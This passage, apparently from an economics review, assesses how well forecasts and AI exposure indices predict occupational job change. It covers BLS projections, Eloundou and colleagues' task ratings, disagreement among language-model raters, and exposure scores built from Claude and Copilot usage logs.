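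Blinder was right that people could do these jobs remotely. The Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023) found that a job's risk rating was unrelated to job loss but increasingly related to remote work, because firms hired remote workers inside the United States. Ozimek's employer, Upwork, profits from remote work and so had an interest in that conclusion, but the job counts don't depend on it.

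Atalay found slightly more predictive power in an offshorability index, which explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in growth between 2010 and 2019. That index averages Blinder's with another that gives higher scores to routine jobs, so some of its predictive power may again come from routine work.

### The record of official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections for every occupation, which are a useful benchmark because they are meant as forecasts. It starts with population, economic growth and the share of people in the labour force, then projects each industry's sales and the number of workers needed to produce them. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations. If manufacturing falls from 50 to 20 per cent of all jobs and half of its workers are in production, production jobs in manufacturing fall from 25 to 10 per cent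 of all jobs. In practice, the BLS also adjusts the mix of occupations within each industry.

Atalay found that the BLS projections explained 16.3 per cent of the variation in occupations' growth between 2000 and 2010 and 25.6 per cent between 2010 and 2019, slightly more than the automation scores did. Adding the scores to the projections for the 2010s raised the figure to 33.9 per cent. The scores therefore contained some information that the BLS had missed, but about two-thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

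Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that the BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total amount of change by a factor of two to three. Atalay's regressions imply nearly the same thing. In a regression with one predictor, the spread of actual growth rates ($\sigma_{actual}$) relative to the spread of projected ones ($\sigma_{projected}$) follows from the slope $b$ and the share of variation explained, $R^2$:

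$$\frac{\sigma_{actual}}{\sigma_{projected}} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{R^2}}$$

For the 2010s the slope is 1.079 and $R^2$ is 0.256, which gives a ratio of 2.1. For the 2000s the ratio is 2.3.

The slopes are close to 1, so when the BLS projected that one occupation would grow 10 points faster than another, the first did grow about 10 points faster on average. The projections didn't systematically understate the changes they predicted. They did miss changes that nobody had foreseen, which is why any sensible forecast will vary less than the outcomes. The fastest-growing and fastest-shrinking occupations are therefore likely to move much further than the official figures suggest.

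The BLS projected the combined growth of three computer occupations almost exactly but was badly wrong about how jobs would shift among them. It projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 2.9 per cent between 2008 and 2018, and it fell by 41.3 per cent. It projected growth of 34.0 per cent for software engineers who build applications, and their number rose by 83.4 per cent. Combining Handel's figures for these two occupations and systems engineers gives projected growth of 21.2 per cent and actual growth of 20.9 per cent. Some of the shift may be due to relabelling, since the official classification changed during the decade.

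### Which jobs, and how many

The checks with a comparison group are easiest to judge side by side.

| Forecast and check | Place and period | Growth in jobs marked vulnerable | Growth in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's scores, checked by Coelli and Borland | US, 2013–18 | 7.4% | 10.9% (all other occupations) |
| The same scores over a longer period | US, 2010–18 | 12.0% | 15.5% (all other occupations) |
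| OECD risk estimates, checked by Georgieff and Milanez | 21 countries, 2012–19 | 6% | 18% (low-risk jobs) |
| 27 named occupations, checked by Handel | US, 2008–18 | 7.5% | 6.6% (all jobs) |
| Frey and Osborne's scores, checked by Broady and colleagues | US, 2019–24, 70 occupations | −3% | 8% (low-risk occupations) |

In four of the five rows, the vulnerable jobs did worse than the comparison group, so the forecasts had some success at predicting which jobs would grow more slowly. The vulnerable jobs shrank in only one row, by 3 per cent. These results don't support using a high-risk share to estimate how many jobs will disappear.

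The number of jobs in an occupation is harder to forecast because it depends on how many jobs the whole economy creates. The BLS models this explicitly, yet it expected 15.3 million new jobs between 2008 and 2018, and the economy added only 10.0 million. That error is larger than the combined loss in the 81 occupations that Handel found had lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Those occupations lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all US jobs in 1999, while total employment rose by 19 million.

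Handel uses such figures to judge the popular reading of the 47 per cent estimate, that nearly half of all jobs will vanish in twenty years. An occupation would have to shrink by about 25 per cent a decade to lose that share of its jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held only 9 per cent of jobs. Anyone who forecasts a loss on that scale needs a reason to expect change several times faster than in those two decades, and current AI may turn out to be one. Nearly all of these records cover earlier software and robots, so they are better evidence about the forecasting methods than about what AI will do.

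A forecast for a single occupation may be correct for reasons largely unrelated to its method. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation, and the occupation lost 51 per cent of its jobs between 2008 and 2018. The BLS attributes most of that fall to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which made it harder to reach people by phone, rather than to machines that could make the calls.

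## Rating tasks against AI capabilities: the exposure indices

Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do an entire job. Most later researchers have scored smaller parts of a job, such as abilities, work activities or tasks, and combined those scores into one per occupation. Economists call a published set of these occupation scores an exposure index. Four indices dominate the research, and only one produces a number that could be read as a share of a job.

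### Abilities, patents and a questionnaire

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) left tasks out altogether. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and the 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and finger dexterity. They asked crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, whether each application was related to each ability. The average answer is a score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure $A_j$, and an occupation's score is a weighted average over the abilities it needs:

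$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij},\qquad \text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure, $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that occupation $k$ requires, and $I_{jk}$ is how important the ability is to that occupation. Suppose two jobs need only written comprehension, which has an exposure of 6, and finger dexterity, which has an exposure of 1. If an editor's weights (level times importance) for these abilities are 20 and 4, the editor scores (6 × 20 + 1 × 4) / 24, or about 5.2. A watch repairer with weights of 6 and 18 scores 2.25.

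According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Felten's team rescaled the published scores across 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore puts an occupation well above the average, but nobody can convert it into a share of tasks. And because the formula is an average, a job that needs both reading and dexterity gets a middling score, even if AI couldn't do the job at all without hands.

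Webb (2020) used patents, reasoning that they show what inventors want a technology to do. Webb picked out AI patents by their wording. Software reduced the patent titles to verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", grouped similar objects and counted how often each pair appeared. It broke up O\*NET's task descriptions in the same way. A doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition scores highly if many AI patents are about diagnosing something similar. Webb averaged the task scores within each occupation and converted the averages into percentile ranks from 1 to 100.

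This method doesn't use raters to judge tasks, so opinions about AI affect the results less. But a patent describes what an inventor hoped to protect, whether or not the invention worked, and the patents Webb used predate ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a questionnaire about what makes work suitable for machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Crowd workers rated work activities on a five-point scale against statements about, for instance, whether the information needed is already digital, whether it soon becomes clear if a result is right, and whether the work can tolerate errors. The questionnaire covered 2,069 "detailed work activities", which O\*NET uses to describe what tasks in different occupations have in common, according to *Methodology for AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk* by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University.

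The resulting suitability scores are close together. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) compares indices across 750 occupations. Their suitability scores range from 2.60 to 3.55, and half of the occupations score between 2.84 and 3.12. Small differences in how raters use a five-point scale could therefore reorder many occupations.

### Could AI halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a more concrete question, and their answers became the standard ratings. For each task or activity, a rater decides whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". The rater then picks a category:

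- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or the quality drops.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot by itself could halve the time.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot by itself couldn't halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of the model could.

Raters also had a category for tasks that need image capabilities, E3, which the team merged with E2 in its analysis. The team calls the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but raters could apply it easily, and the team set it high because it expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

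The team used the categories to calculate the exposed share of an occupation's tasks in three ways, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts. It labeled the three measures α, β and ζ (zeta), though some later papers write γ (gamma) for ζ.

| Weighting | Credit for E1 | Credit for E2 | Average share of tasks, human raters | Average share of tasks, GPT-4 | Workers in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed |
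|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| β | 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 34% | 19% |
| ζ | 1 | 1 | 46% | 55% | 49% |

The paper's best-known findings are that about 80 per cent of American workers have at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed and that 19 per cent have at least half exposed. Both figures use β, which gives E2 tasks half credit. If 20 per cent of an occupation's tasks are E2 and none are E1, its β is 10 per cent. Its workers then count towards the 80 per cent, although a chatbot by itself couldn't halve the time for any of their tasks. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks has a β of 50 per cent, so its workers count towards the 19 per cent.

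Nor does a share of exposed tasks convert neatly into time saved. A task that AI makes 45 per cent quicker counts as unexposed, and a task whose time AI halves counts the same as one that AI does completely. Suppose that every label is right and that directly exposed tasks fill a fraction $S$ of working hours. Those tasks save between half and all of their time, and the others save anything from nothing to just under half. The total saving $T$ must therefore lie in this range:

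$$\frac{S}{2}\;\le\;T\;<\;S+\frac{1-S}{2}$$

If $S$ is 30 per cent, AI could save anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent of the working week. The rubric was not designed to measure time saved, so this range limits how people can use the scores but is not a mistake in them.

### Scoring one software task

One O\*NET statement for software developers combines testing, programming and documentation, and begins with "Develop or direct". A rater applying the 2023 rubric could justify putting it in any of the three categories.

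If the rater pictures a developer writing a short script, its tests and a page of instructions, a chatbot could plausibly halve the time, so the task is E1. If the rater pictures a change to a large private codebase, the chatbot would need software that fetches the surrounding code, so the task is E2. If the rater focuses on the word "direct", the task is mostly a manager deciding what to test and who should do it, which could be E0.

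With equal weights, moving this statement from E1 to E2 lowers the developer's α by about 6 percentage points and β by 3, and leaves ζ unchanged. But coding, testing and documentation take up 16 of the hypothetical developer's 40 hours, so the rating applies to 40 per cent of the working time.

A rater in 2026 would face much the same ambiguity. In the rubric for their 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues describe the AI as an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software but has no custom connection to a company's systems. The rater also has to split the task into two to five subtasks and label it according to whichever takes up most of the time. A rater who thinks most of the time goes to writing code would probably choose E1, while one who thinks it goes to understanding a company's private systems would choose E2.

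### People and GPT-4 as raters

The 2023 ratings were judgments, made without timing any of these tasks. The authors labelled the activities that clearly need physical effort or dexterity. Contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the remaining activities and a subset of the tasks. An early version of GPT-4 separately rated every task, using instructions that the team had adjusted to bring its ratings closer to a sample of the authors' labels.

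The contractors knew the models well but not the jobs, and they mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques at a window and an online merchant emailing a confirmation. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would have to come from people who do the work, or at least know it in depth.

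People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (α) for 80.8 per cent of tasks, but each gave the E1 label to about 15 per cent of tasks, and two raters assigning E1 labels at random at that rate would agree about 75 per cent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had labelled E1. The correlation between the two sets of labels is 0.22. The rates of agreement and labelling imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1.

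Agreement on ζ was almost the same, at 82.1 per cent, but random labelling would produce only about 50 per cent, and the correlation is 0.65. The raters broadly agreed on which tasks some AI software might speed up, but agreed much less on which tasks a chatbot could already speed up. The second judgement matters more to anyone using the ratings to describe the present.

The lists of most exposed occupations differ accordingly, and the human raters' top five by α has no occupation in common with GPT-4's. The human raters' list includes interpreters and translators, survey researchers and poets, and GPT-4's includes mathematicians, correspondence clerks and blockchain engineers. By ζ, the human raters rated 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 rated 86 as fully exposed.

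Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. A second, slightly different set of instructions lowered GPT-4's average score across occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. Scores for whole occupations are steadier than scores for tasks because averaging over twenty tasks cancels some of the errors. But averaging doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction, such as the gap between the two sets of instructions.

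### Indices that measure different things

In the comparison by Frank and colleagues, one score explained on average only 11 per cent of the variance in another. The median was 6.8 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. Even the closest pair, two scores that Webb built with the same method for AI patents and software patents, share only 49 per cent of their variance.

These numbers make the problem look slightly worse than it is. Frank and colleagues included measures not designed for AI, such as the share of workers with a degree and a score for routine manual work. Robots, image recognition and chatbots also affect different jobs, so indices of their effects shouldn't match.

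Exposure indices agree more when they measure the same kind of technology. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) introduces an index that records which kind of technology could do each piece of work. Its overall exposure score correlates only weakly with the older indices, at 0.22 with the 2023 ratings and 0.05 with Webb's robot score. But the share of work it classes as suited to language-model-style AI correlates at 0.78 with the 2023 ratings, and the share that needs physical execution correlates at 0.72 with Webb's robot score. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which technology a researcher has in mind, which the phrase "exposed to AI" does not specify.

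Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about jobs depending on which index they use. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, linked each of six measures to the same US census survey data for 2015 to 2024. Their estimates of the change in employment after 2022 differed by a factor of eleven, and the sign depended on whether they used the language-model ratings or Webb's patent score.

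Their remedy is to treat each index as an imperfect reading of one hidden quantity:

$$M^{(s)}=\mu_s(E)+U^{(s)}$$

Here $E$ is an occupation's true exposure, $M^{(s)}$ is its score on index $s$, $\mu_s$ is a curve that rises with exposure, and $U^{(s)}$ is random error. The curve allows for an index that, for example, gives all the highly exposed jobs similar scores near the top of its scale. Comparing several indices shows how much their curves differ, which puts a bound on how far those differences can distort an employment estimate. A statistical test indicated that Webb's index measures something different from the others. For the other five, the uncertainty from the curves was only 1.23 per cent of the combined estimate.

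That small figure depends on the errors in different indices being unrelated. Four of the five remaining indices are language-model ratings of O\*NET tasks, and the fifth, the AIOE, also draws on O\*NET. If language models all tend to overrate tasks that sound like paperwork, combining four of these indices won't remove the error. Ogut and Yin present the exercise as a way to reconcile measures and don't claim to have estimated AI's effect on jobs. Employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022, mainly because of the pandemic.

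### The same rubric, newer models

Exposure scores depend on the rater, even when every rater uses the same definition of exposure. In the study by Yin and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all applied the 2023 rubric, but their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* gives the lowest and highest averages as 0.14 and 0.51, and reports that the models agreed on between 57 and 73 per cent of task labels.

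Summaries for general readers describe this range inconsistently. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor treats it as a share of occupations. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI*, a news article about the same study, describes it as the share of tasks in the average job, and says that between 3 and 51 per cent of occupations counted as high risk. The study's abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, which fits the share-of-tasks description. The IZA article also says that higher exposure predicted job gains under one model, but the study's county-level estimate for that model was statistically insignificant, so although positive, it is not evidence of gains.

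Northwestern's article gives the example of accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated much lower. Accountants were also among the most disputed of the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled in 2013, so using language models instead of a workshop to rate occupations hasn't settled what AI can do in accounting.

The rubric may contribute to this gap as much as the models do. To assign an E2 label, a rater must imagine software that someone could build, and the rubric sets no limit on how much to imagine. More specific instructions seem to narrow the gap. *What Jobs Can AI Learn* scores how well AI could learn a task by trial and error, and its average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100 with three different models as raters. Mouchel and colleagues gave each of seven models background evidence and had it break the task into steps. The models' average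 scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369, a 1.8-fold gap. These studies used different models from Yin's, so the comparison only suggests that the rubric matters.

When language models rate tasks, their assumptions about AI also determine the result, as the technologists' did in 2013, though the models have no personal interest in the outcome. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach. They add that researchers can't update the scores simply by running the old rubric through a newer model, since the new scores would differ systematically from the old ones even if AI's abilities hadn't changed.

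### What an update changes

The 2023 ratings used a rubric whose chatbot was of the GPT-3.5 generation, handled only text and code, and couldn't use other software by itself. Much of the software that raters had to imagine, including tools that read and edit a whole codebase, now exists. Lund and colleagues say the scores are still central to the debate about the future of work, but think the scores' limitations have grown as people use them further from the time and purpose for which Eloundou's team made them.

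The old ratings are still useful as a broad division of tasks. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 68 per cent of recorded use of the company's model Claude fell on tasks with the top rating in 2023, although raters had put only about one task in seven in that category. Only 3 per cent fell on tasks rated as unexposed.

Mouchel and colleagues' index shows less exposure than GPT-4's 2023 ratings, although an update should presumably show more. The average task score is 0.348 in the 2023 ratings, 0.311 in the new index and 0.257 in a version adjusted to fit records of Claude use. AI hasn't become less capable since 2023, so the drop must come from the method.

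Most of the difference between GPT-4's ratings and those of the seven new raters comes from the E2 and E3 categories. GPT-4 put 41.4 per cent of tasks in these categories, while the new raters put only 12 to 24 per cent there because they seldom gave credit for software that doesn't yet exist. Six of the seven gave more E1 labels, which mark direct exposure, than GPT-4 had. The count of exposed workers therefore depends heavily on the credit given to E2 and E3 tasks. The table shows how many million American workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

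| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings (GPT-4) | 2026 index | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 ratings put between 4 and 57 per cent of workers above the line, depending on a number the researcher chooses. If only direct exposure counts, the update at least roughly doubles the number of exposed workers, as one would expect after three years of progress. But Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the models and the instructions together, so the table can't show how much of the increase is due to better AI.

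Calibrating the index, which means fitting it to real use, may not correct the raters. Mouchel and colleagues weighted the scores of seven models so that their average came as close as possible to how much people used Claude for each task. Only 7.6 per cent of tasks had recorded use above the reporting threshold, and the average usage score was 0.067. The strictest model's average score was 0.205, and no weighting could bring the index's average below that. The best fit therefore put 51 per cent of the weight on that model and none on two of the others.

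The adjusted scores are lower mainly because most tasks have no recorded use, which may reflect slow adoption or use of other companies' products. The fitting only slightly raised the correlation with Anthropic's usage measure across occupations, from 0.662 to 0.686, compared with 0.640 for the 2023 ratings. It also shifted exposure towards well-paid work, where Claude's users are concentrated. Average exposure among the best-paid fifth of workers is 2.8 times that of the worst-paid fifth in the 2023 ratings, 3.9 times in the new index and 4.9 times after the fitting.

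Mouchel and colleagues publish both versions and rerun the index on a schedule so that users can compare releases task by task. Users need repeated measurements made with the same method to separate progress in AI from changes in method, and the 2023 ratings came with no plan to repeat them.

### Do the rankings hold?

Several researchers defend the indices by arguing that raters disagree about the level of exposure but agree on how tasks or occupations rank. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports average scores of 47.1 from Claude, 42.7 from Gemini, 40.9 from GPT and 27.3 from DeepSeek, and concludes that the models "differ in levels rather than in ranking". In *What Jobs Can AI Learn*, occupation scores from the main rating model correlate at 0.97 with those from each of two other models. Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index has a rank correlation of 0.91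 with the 2023 ratings but counts 6 million fewer workers as exposed.

Other comparisons are much less reassuring. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had two Claude models and a small OpenAI model score the same 114 work tasks. The Claude models' scores correlated at 0.77 with each other, but only at 0.41 and 0.31 with the OpenAI model's. The sample is small and the OpenAI model was old, so this is weak evidence that newer models' ratings are unreliable. It does suggest that a high correlation between two models from the same company is little evidence that either is right. Northwestern's article quotes Yin saying that the rankings in the three-model study "barely correlate with each other", but gives no figure.

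If one rater scored every occupation 0.2 higher than another did, a regression of employment on either set of scores would have the same slope. If one rater's scores were also proportionally more spread out, the slope would change in size but keep its sign and statistical significance. Yin and colleagues' county-level employment estimate changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, so the models must have disagreed about the order of occupations or the relative distances between them.

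A rank correlation of 0.9 is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that two indices sort all occupations into the same $k$ equal groups, from least to most exposed, but that within each group their orderings are unrelated. The expected rank correlation between them is then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

Two indices could have a correlation of 0.89 even if they agreed only on which occupations have low, medium and high exposure, and not at all on how occupations rank within those groups. With two groups instead of three, the correlation would be 0.75.

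Some occupations score very differently on indices that rank the whole economy similarly. Between the 2023 ratings and the fitted 2026 index, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. The overall correlation drops from 0.91 to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts and hypothetical software gets no credit.

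The defence therefore holds for broad groups. A study that compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth will probably put most jobs in the right group. The defence doesn't hold for a paralegal looking up a single score, or for a government choosing which of two professions should get retraining money first. Using several raters at least shows how uncertain the scores are. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI* (2025) uses several models and several sets of instructions. It also combines the ratings with survey answers from British workers, so two people with the same job title can get different scores.

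### AI or office work?

In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI*, Rai (2026) argues that rankings are stable because raters recognise desk work, rather than because they know what AI can do. Rai finds that the AIOE and the 2023 ratings largely restate how cognitive an occupation's work is, which economists were already measuring before modern AI. Rai attributes this to how the scores are built, since people and language models asked whether AI is related to some work tend to say yes to anything that involves thinking and writing. Webb's patent score doesn't have this problem, though Rai notes that nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure well.

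This is a short paper by one author, but other evidence agrees with it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Yu, 2026) found that occupations with higher exposure scores have fewer unpleasant working conditions, such as hazards and machine-paced work. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and pay, the link to the 2023 ratings became statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the link to the AIOE remained. Much of the 2023 ratings' apparent link to working conditions therefore reflected the difference between office jobs and manual ones.

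Some overlap is expected, because language models work on text and an accurate score for them should be higher for people who handle text all day. The 2023 ratings also distinguish between kinds of mental work, which a pure measure of cognitive work wouldn't do. In the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, exposure rose strongly with an occupation's need for programming and writing skills and fell with its need for science and critical thinking. The skills overlap heavily, so the individual estimates are rough, but the contrast between programming and science is large.

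Rai's objection matters most for difference-in-differences studies of employment. If the score mainly identifies office jobs, any slump in office work would look like an effect of AI in these studies. Rai recommends controlling for cognitive content, which means comparing occupations that are equally cognitive but differently exposed. This leaves much less variation in the scores, and what remains comes from comparisons within professional work, such as between paralegals and paediatricians, where the raters disagree most.

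The objection also applies to Ogut and Yin's attempt to build a consensus from several indices. They excluded Webb's index because it behaved differently from the other five, but Webb's is the one that Rai found was not a proxy for cognitive work. The other five may agree because they measure exposure to AI, or because they measure which jobs people do at a desk. Adding more ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

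## Counting what people use AI for

The exposure indices are based on opinions about what AI could do. AI companies also have records of what people ask their products to do, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published research that sorts those conversations into kinds of work. Economists now use the results as exposure scores. If thousands of people keep bringing a task to a chatbot, the chatbot probably helps them with it, and measuring this use doesn't require guesses about future software. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and converting those conversations into a share of a job takes several debatable steps.

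### From a conversation to a score

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic built observed exposure from records of Claude's use in August and November 2025. The records include chats and API traffic, meaning requests that other companies' software sends directly to Claude. A program compares the text of each conversation with O\*NET's task statements and assigns it to the closest match. The program doesn't use the user's occupation, so a teacher who asks for a spreadsheet macro adds to the count for a programming task.

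A task then has to pass two tests. It needs at least 100 work-related observations, which Mouchel and colleagues put at about 0.0025 per cent of traffic (so the whole sample must hold around four million). The 2023 ratings must also score it at 0.5 or more. Tasks that pass get a weight between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far people hand the work over to Claude instead of doing it with Claude's help. Tasks that fail get zero:

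$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[n_i\ge 100]\times\mathbf{1}[\beta_i\ge 0.5]\times\alpha_i,\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of observations for task $i$, $\beta_i$ is its 2023 rating and $\alpha_i$ is the weight for how people use Claude. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the occupation's observed exposure, and $w_i$ is the share of working time task $i$ takes, which Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate.

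Suppose the logs contain plenty of conversations about coding, testing and documentation, but only 90 about code review. People hand over testing and documentation completely and use Claude as an assistant for coding. For the hypothetical developer with a 40-hour week, half of the 10 hours of coding count towards the score, as do all 6 hours of testing and documentation. Code review adds nothing because 90 conversations are too few to count. The score is 11/40, or 27.5 per cent. Another 20 conversations about code review, all of them assisted, would raise it to 32.5 per cent, even though the developer's job had not changed.

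Counting assisted use at half weight is a convention, and the level of the score depends on it. The same developer would score 40 per cent if assisted use counted in full and about 21 per cent if it counted at a quarter weight. Anthropic acknowledges "judgment calls involved at every step" but reports that the ranking of jobs barely changes under the alternatives, which is reassuring for comparisons between jobs.

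Anthropic counts a chat as automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or goes back only to ask for corrections. A person still wrote the request and received the answer, so a high weight doesn't show that AI completed the task on its own.

### Programmers at 75 per cent

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers score 67 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards.

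The 75 per cent means that tasks filling at least 75 per cent of a programmer's estimated hours passed both tests, since no task can count for more than its full time. It doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work, because a hundred conversations can be enough for a task to pass, whoever typed them, even if most programmers never use AI for it.

Across all computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33 per cent, while theoretical exposure based on the 2023 ratings is 94 per cent. Anthropic presents this gap as room for AI use to grow, which explains part of it, but part comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every task in the field but always as an assistant, the field would score 50 per cent, so observed exposure could reach 94 per cent only if nearly all use became automated.

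The logs contain information that the ratings lack. Mouchel and colleagues took only the tasks that the 2023 ratings class as feasible and tested how well the ratings predict which of them people use Claude for. When they compared a task with recorded use to one without, the ratings ranked the task with recorded use higher about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Finding out which feasible tasks people have started doing with AI therefore requires usage data of some kind.

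Anthropic's latest usage report, the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work now happens in long sessions where Claude acts by itself. In the median chat that produced a blog post, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, the company's tool for these long sessions, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Scores based on 2025 traffic probably understate how much work people now delegate.

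The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates rose with their occupations' observed exposure but were consistently higher than it. Anthropic attributes the gap to few people doing every task on their occupation's list and to the survey mostly reaching keen users. People with at least 15 years in work put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, and Anthropic thinks experienced workers may have know-how that AI can't easily copy. About 30 per cent of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, so the results are weak evidence about the wider workforce.

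### Microsoft's version

*Working with AI*, a Microsoft study, analyzed about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. It sorted them by 332 work activities that many occupations share, rather than by job-specific tasks. A language model marked every activity that matched the user's goal and, separately, every activity the AI performed. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is repairing equipment and the AI's action is explaining.

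An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of use. Its credit is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, multiplied by the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. If those shares are 80 and 50 per cent, the activity earns 0.4 of its weight in the occupation. The researchers chose the 0.05 per cent threshold because it best separated occupations from one another, and they warn that the scores depend strongly on it. The scores can therefore rank occupations, but they are not estimates of the share of a job that AI can automate.

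Microsoft's scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings but at only 0.13 with wages. In contrast, workers in Anthropic's most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more than those with no exposure. Part of the difference between these wage findings may come from differences between people who use a free general chatbot and people who use Claude. Microsoft has since revised its paper, but the scores are still based on the 2024 conversations. The scores rose over the nine months of conversations, mainly because people used Copilot for more varied activities. Three-quarters of use came from 20 kinds of goal in the first month and from 28 kinds in the last month.

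### Agreement with the official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory checked observed exposure against the BLS projections of employment in each occupation from 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship.

Anthropic describes the relationship between observed exposure and projected job growth as slight and calls it "some validation", which is fair. The slope implies that projected growth over a decade is about 4.5 points lower for programmers, whose exposure is 75 per cent, than for a job with no exposure. For comparison, the BLS projection for programmer jobs between 2008 and 2018 missed the actual change by 38 points. Yin and Ogut reran the comparison, and their slope and standard error imply that observed exposure accounts for only about 2 per cent of the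 variation in projected growth.

The larger problem is that BLS projections explained about a quarter of the variation in occupations' growth in the 2010s, so a score could match them perfectly and still miss most of the variation in actual growth. If BLS analysts and AI researchers both expect clerical and coding work to decline, their numbers will also agree whether or not they are right. Anthropic has also tested its scores against actual unemployment and hiring, and found little effect so far apart from tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

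The check also gives different answers with different usage data, so the BLS projections don't track AI use in general. Yin and Ogut kept the BLS projections and the regression and replaced only the exposure score. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with projected growth 0.70 points lower under Anthropic's score, 1.50 points lower under Microsoft's, and 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT's usage shares. The ChatGPT estimate is crude because OpenAI publishes those shares only for broad groups of occupations. But a national survey that asked workers whether they use AI at work also gave a positive figure, 1.67 points, though for only 270 occupations.

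### Whose conversations?

Yin and Ogut attribute much of this instability to whose conversations are in the logs. The table compares each occupational group's share of American jobs with its share of Claude conversations in Anthropic's February 2026 data.

| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise (API) conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
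| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Some of this imbalance is real, because Claude is more useful to a programmer than to a lorry driver. In the late-2024 survey that Yin and Ogut use, 48 per cent of computer and mathematical workers said they used generative AI at work, four times the 12 per cent in a group of service jobs that includes food preparation, cleaning and care. But the computer jobs account for about 70 times as many consumer Claude conversations per worker as those service jobs. Heavy users explain part of the gap between the two ratios, and the data come from different dates, but Claude's particular appeal to programmers probably explains a good deal of it too.

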